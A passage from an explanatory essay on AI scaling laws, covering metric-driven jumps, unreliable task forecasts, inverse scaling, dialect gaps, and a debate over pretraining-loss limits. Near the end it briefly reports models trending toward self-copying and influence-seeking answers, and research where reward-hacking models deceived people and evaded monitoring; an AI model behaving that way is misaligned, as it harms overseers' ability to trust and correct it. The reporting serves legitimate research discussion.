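Plotted against the logarithm of size, this formula gives an S-shaped curve, which fitted their data closely. A longer answer, meaning a larger N, moves the curve towards larger models without making it steeper, so the formula doesn't support Yue and colleagues' claim that longer answers make the rise sharper. They found an α below 0.1 for first choices, and even with an α of 0.1, a tenfold increase in size can add at most about 8.5 percentage points, however long the answer is. All-or-nothing scoring alone therefore can't turn slow progress on ordinary text into a dramatic jump. Accuracy on the task's own tokens would have to improve much faster than it does on ordinary text, as it might in arithmetic.

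A jump in scores that comes from the choice of metric can still matter to users. For example, a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct is unusable. Per-digit accuracy is better for forecasting, but the share of phone numbers that are entirely correct better reflects usefulness.

On multiple-choice tests, a larger model can predict the correct answer better than a smaller one and still get the question wrong. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It picks the correct option. A larger model gives the correct option 0.05 but one wrong option 0.06, so it picks the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied this in five model families and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*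 They found that each step in the calculation from raw probabilities to the final score weakened the relationship with scale. To forecast a score, researchers would also have to forecast the probabilities of the specific wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible.

Loss also depends heavily on how confident a model is when it is wrong. Suppose model A answers nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.95 each time, but gives the correct answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.001. Model B gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on seven questions and 0.4 on the other three. Model A is more accurate (90% against 70%), but its loss is higher (0.74 against 0.52). *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy rises enough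 to match.

### How many tasks follow a trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined how often these problems spoil a forecast. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and looked for a close fit to this formula:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted it well. On some of the others, scores fell as loss improved (inverse scaling) or changed direction (nonmonotonic scaling). On others, scores improved erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

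Better models also score higher on some tasks outside the 39%, but those scores improve erratically or suddenly, so researchers can't easily extend the trend to larger models. The classification also depends on the set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks with the same tasks in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, and three behaved differently in the two studies. CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ showed a trend in the first but not in the second, whose models were too similar in loss for a trend to appear. With a wider range of models, some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues classified as trendless might prove predictable.

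The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. To compare models trained on different text collections, researchers have to choose a common test text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on the question-answering task CoQA than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better at equal loss, although the CoQA scores had not changed. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so a C4 model that predicts code as well as a RedPajama model is probably stronger overall.

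Gadre and colleagues had concluded from the same experiments that performance scales reliably, but they meant the average over many tasks. Both conclusions can be correct. If the noise in 46 task scores is independent, averaging reduces it to about a seventh. Averaging also blends sudden rises at different points into a gradual one. A developer may therefore be able to forecast the average well but not the score on the one task that a customer cares about.

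### Better scoring and better forecasts

A better scoring method removes some of the unpredictability. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall et al., 2025) compares three ways of scoring MMLU.

| What the model must predict | Variation in loss that scale explains | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of the correct option | 28% | 82.0% |
| The text of the correct option, without seeing a list of options | 68% | 57.7% |
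| The letter and text together, after seeing the list | 61% | 81.3% |

With the last method, Held and colleagues could predict MMLU accuracy in two steps. They estimated loss from training computation, then used an S-shaped curve to estimate accuracy from loss. The curve also worked for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, which they had not used to fit it. MMLU had a reputation for unpredictable jumps, so this is good evidence that the usual format caused much of the trouble. They report similar success on several other tasks, but this doesn't show that every irregular task can be repaired in this way.

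Researchers can also drop the assumption that every task follows the same kind of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) trains a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts a model's scores for the rest of a training run from its scores during the first fifth and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves that researchers normally fit, even though those curves had the advantage of using the model's true future loss.

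| Task | Error from always guessing the task's average score | Error from an S-shaped curve | Error from NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| BoolQ | 7.0 points | 6.5 points | 5.3 points |

On MMLU and BoolQ, predicting scores from the future loss was hardly better than guessing the average score. This is partly because average loss discards information. Two models can have the same average even if one is moderately good on every token and the other is excellent on some and poor on the rest. But the individual token probabilities accounted for only about 10% of NeuNeu's improvement over the curves, while about 90% came from using earlier scores on the task and a more flexible method. When Hu and colleagues gave the network the average loss as well as earlier scores, it did no better than with the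 scores alone.

NeuNeu also predicted performance on 13 tasks it had not seen in training, and was more accurate than curves fitted to those tasks. But it forecasts the rest of a training run that has already begun, which is easier than forecasting a much larger model before anyone trains it. Most of the models were small, the largest having 12 billion parameters, and all the tasks were classification tasks. When predicting which of two training runs would end with the better score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves.

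### Separating size from ability

A forecast can be accurate without identifying the ability behind a score, because much of what benchmarks have in common may be model size. The two usual approaches to identifying abilities are factor analysis and scaling laws based on benchmark scores. Kearns argues that factor analysis ignores model size, so what it presents as an ability is often a proxy for size, and that scaling laws ignore measurement error, so the abilities they extract fit the quirks of the benchmarks too closely.

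Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

size → capabilities → scores, with measurement error

An AI model's size helps predict its capabilities, and its capabilities predict its benchmark scores with some error. An unusual score may therefore reflect a flaw in the benchmark, such as mislabelled questions, rather than a new ability.

Kearns tested this on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Relative to its complexity, the structured model fitted the scores better than factor analysis did, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach. The predictions matter more than the fit, because a statistical model can fit existing scores well without measuring any real abilities. The main weakness is still that the model uses parameter count to measure size, so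 differences in training could look like differences in a particular ability.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Early results suggested that larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such tasks, and gave prizes to eleven. Wei and colleagues then tested those eleven on larger models. As model size increased, scores kept falling on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose on one.

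Such a recovery could happen if models become large enough to make a particular mistake before they are large enough to avoid it. Suppose the task is to write out a proverb with a different last word. A small model hasn't memorized the proverb, a medium-sized one has and completes it as usual, and a large one follows the instruction. A researcher who tested only the small and medium-sized models would conclude that increasing size makes models worse at following instructions.

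Lourie and colleagues found more cases of inverse scaling among the 46 tasks, so it hasn't disappeared. But a decline in performance over one range of model sizes is weak evidence about larger models. The tasks on which larger models did worse therefore give Diaz and Madaio weaker support, unless someone repeats those tests on current models.

Size can also increase behaviour that developers don't want. Held and colleagues used 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour and measured the probability that models assigned to the risky answers. With more computation, models became more likely to choose answers that favoured improving or copying themselves and gaining influence. They became no more likely, and in some cases less likely, to choose answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction. However, nearly all the average probabilities were between 49% and 53%, close to chance, so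 these small models had hardly any tendency to choose or avoid the risky answers.

### Whether scale closes gaps

A single scaling curve for everyone can't show whether some groups benefit less than others. Held and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the ratio between two errors. If each error follows a power law, E(F) = αF^(−β), then so does the ratio:

G(F) = E_group(F) / E_baseline(F) = γF^(Δβ)

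Here F is the amount of training computation, γ is the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the group's. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative, because the group is improving faster, and widens if Δβ is positive, even though both errors are falling.

They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 computing operations. For each budget they tried several combinations of model size and amount of data, and used the best one. A model too large for its data would otherwise make scale look less useful than it is.

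On MMLU, they compared the loss on other subject groups with the loss on science and technology. In one of the text collections, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 for science and technology and from 3.16 to 1.61 for the humanities. The humanities loss was 29% higher at the start but only 3% higher at the end, a Δβ of about −0.05. The gaps between subjects also shrank in the other two collections. In the collection with the slowest convergence, the humanities gap fell from 21% to 12%.

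Held and colleagues describe the subjects as converging towards parity, but a power law can't level off at parity. If the trend in the example continued, the humanities would overtake science and technology at about twice the largest budget they tested. The gaps shrank within the tested range, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would stay closed in larger models.

Results for varieties of English were more mixed. Held and colleagues measured how well the models predicted written texts from the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for each variety. Predictions improved with scale for every variety, but at different rates.

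| Variety | Gap with US English, per tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singapore | Narrows by 0 to 0.1 |
| Nigeria | Widens by 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Sri Lanka | Widens by 0.5 to 0.9 |

These differences can change which group is worst off. In one collection, Sri Lankan English started closer to US English than Canadian English did, but fell behind Canadian English at about 3 × 10^19 operations. A developer who tested only small models would have tried to help the wrong group.

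The gap tended to widen more for countries with few English speakers online when researchers compiled the corpus. Across ten varieties, the correlation between the number of speakers online and the change in the gap was between 0.82 and 0.84. The obvious explanation is that the models had seen less text from those countries. But with only ten varieties, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.4, and the number of speakers online is only a proxy for how much of their writing was in the training data.

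Part of the widening could also come from the formula, which assumes that loss can fall to zero, even though some text is harder to predict however good the model is. Suppose the loss on American texts falls from 1.10 to 0.80 and the loss on Nigerian texts falls from 1.15 to 0.85. Both fall by 0.30, but the Nigerian loss goes from 4.5% above the American loss to 6.3% above it. The formula would treat this as slower progress for Nigerian English. The correlation with speakers online makes it unlikely that this explains all of the widening, but a version of the law with a separate minimum for each variety would be a better test. The MMLU result doesn't have this weakness, because the difference between the two losses shrank from 0.71 to 0.05.

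### More data or larger models

Extra computation can be used for a larger model, more data, or both, so Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately. When they increased model size and kept the amount of data fixed, the gaps changed in much the same way as before. When they increased the data and kept model size fixed, performance on all the varieties improved together and the gaps stayed almost unchanged.

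This bears on Diaz and Madaio's argument, which ties the risk to the amount of data. If more data made things worse for smaller groups, the gaps should have widened when only the data grew. But the test used a single tiny model, with 40 million parameters, which may have too little capacity to learn much about rare varieties however many examples it sees. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with up to 100 billion images, more varied data helped rare languages most, so the effect of data on gaps probably depends on the model and the task.

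The other results also come from small models. The largest recent models have used more than 100,000 times as much computation as the largest in this experiment. If the trend continued that far, Nigeria's gap would widen by another 1.5 to 4 percentage points, but no experiment of this kind has tested whether it does. Held and colleagues also did not study the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which developers could use to narrow the gaps.

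Loss on a text also doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. Held and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly studied how differences of this size affect users. A Nigerian lawyer may not notice that a model predicts Nigerian essays 5% less well, or the difference may come from a few local terms that the lawyer needs every day. Because Held and colleagues used the same metric for every variety, their experiment tests whether models improve equally by one standard but can't test Diaz and Madaio's premise that groups need different standards.

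### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI owes most of its intelligence to one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly harness the result. In November 2026, he proposed using loss to compare the most capable models. Developers could then adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

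*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data that OpenAI published with the proposal. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the recent pace, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

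The published values don't show what a model will be able to do at 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is consistent with the results for individual tasks, where loss often failed to predict scores even in small models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden acceleration might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits using only a little test data.

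Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants, so a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also argued that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

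The Chinese column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), by 极客慢生活, reports figures that show how much loss can miss. The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. If Anthropic's index works like Epoch AI's, o3 would score about 85% on a benchmark like WeirdML on which GPT-4o scored 50%. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but is less capable than o1 and o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the two more capable models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

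These figures are a convincing argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements. Loss also seems to be more informative again. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's data to mean that pretraining contributed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, and has improved greatly since GPT-5.3. A measure that missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 could still have provided useful warning of the acceleration in 2026.

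Comparing companies is harder because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A company could therefore stay above a limit of 0.85 by using longer tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and so may understate how much GPT-4o improved.

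Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, as Held and colleagues did for varieties of English, solves this problem. Companies would still have to agree on a test text, and that choice can matter a lot, as a comparison of C4 and RedPajama models shows. OpenAI's test consists of its own code, so it is a poor measure of how well a model predicts medical notes or Swahili. Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between models of the same family, which avoid most of these difficulties.

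A limit could also lead companies to stop pretraining once they reached it and spend their remaining computation on reinforcement learning. Their models would then become more capable while their loss stayed the same, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. Reinforcement learning has its own risks, because it rewards whatever scores well, including cheating. The Chinese column cites November 2025 Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring. Developers could reduce the incentive to shift computation to reinforcement learning by also limiting capability after all training, but they would need a capability metric that companies can't easily game either.
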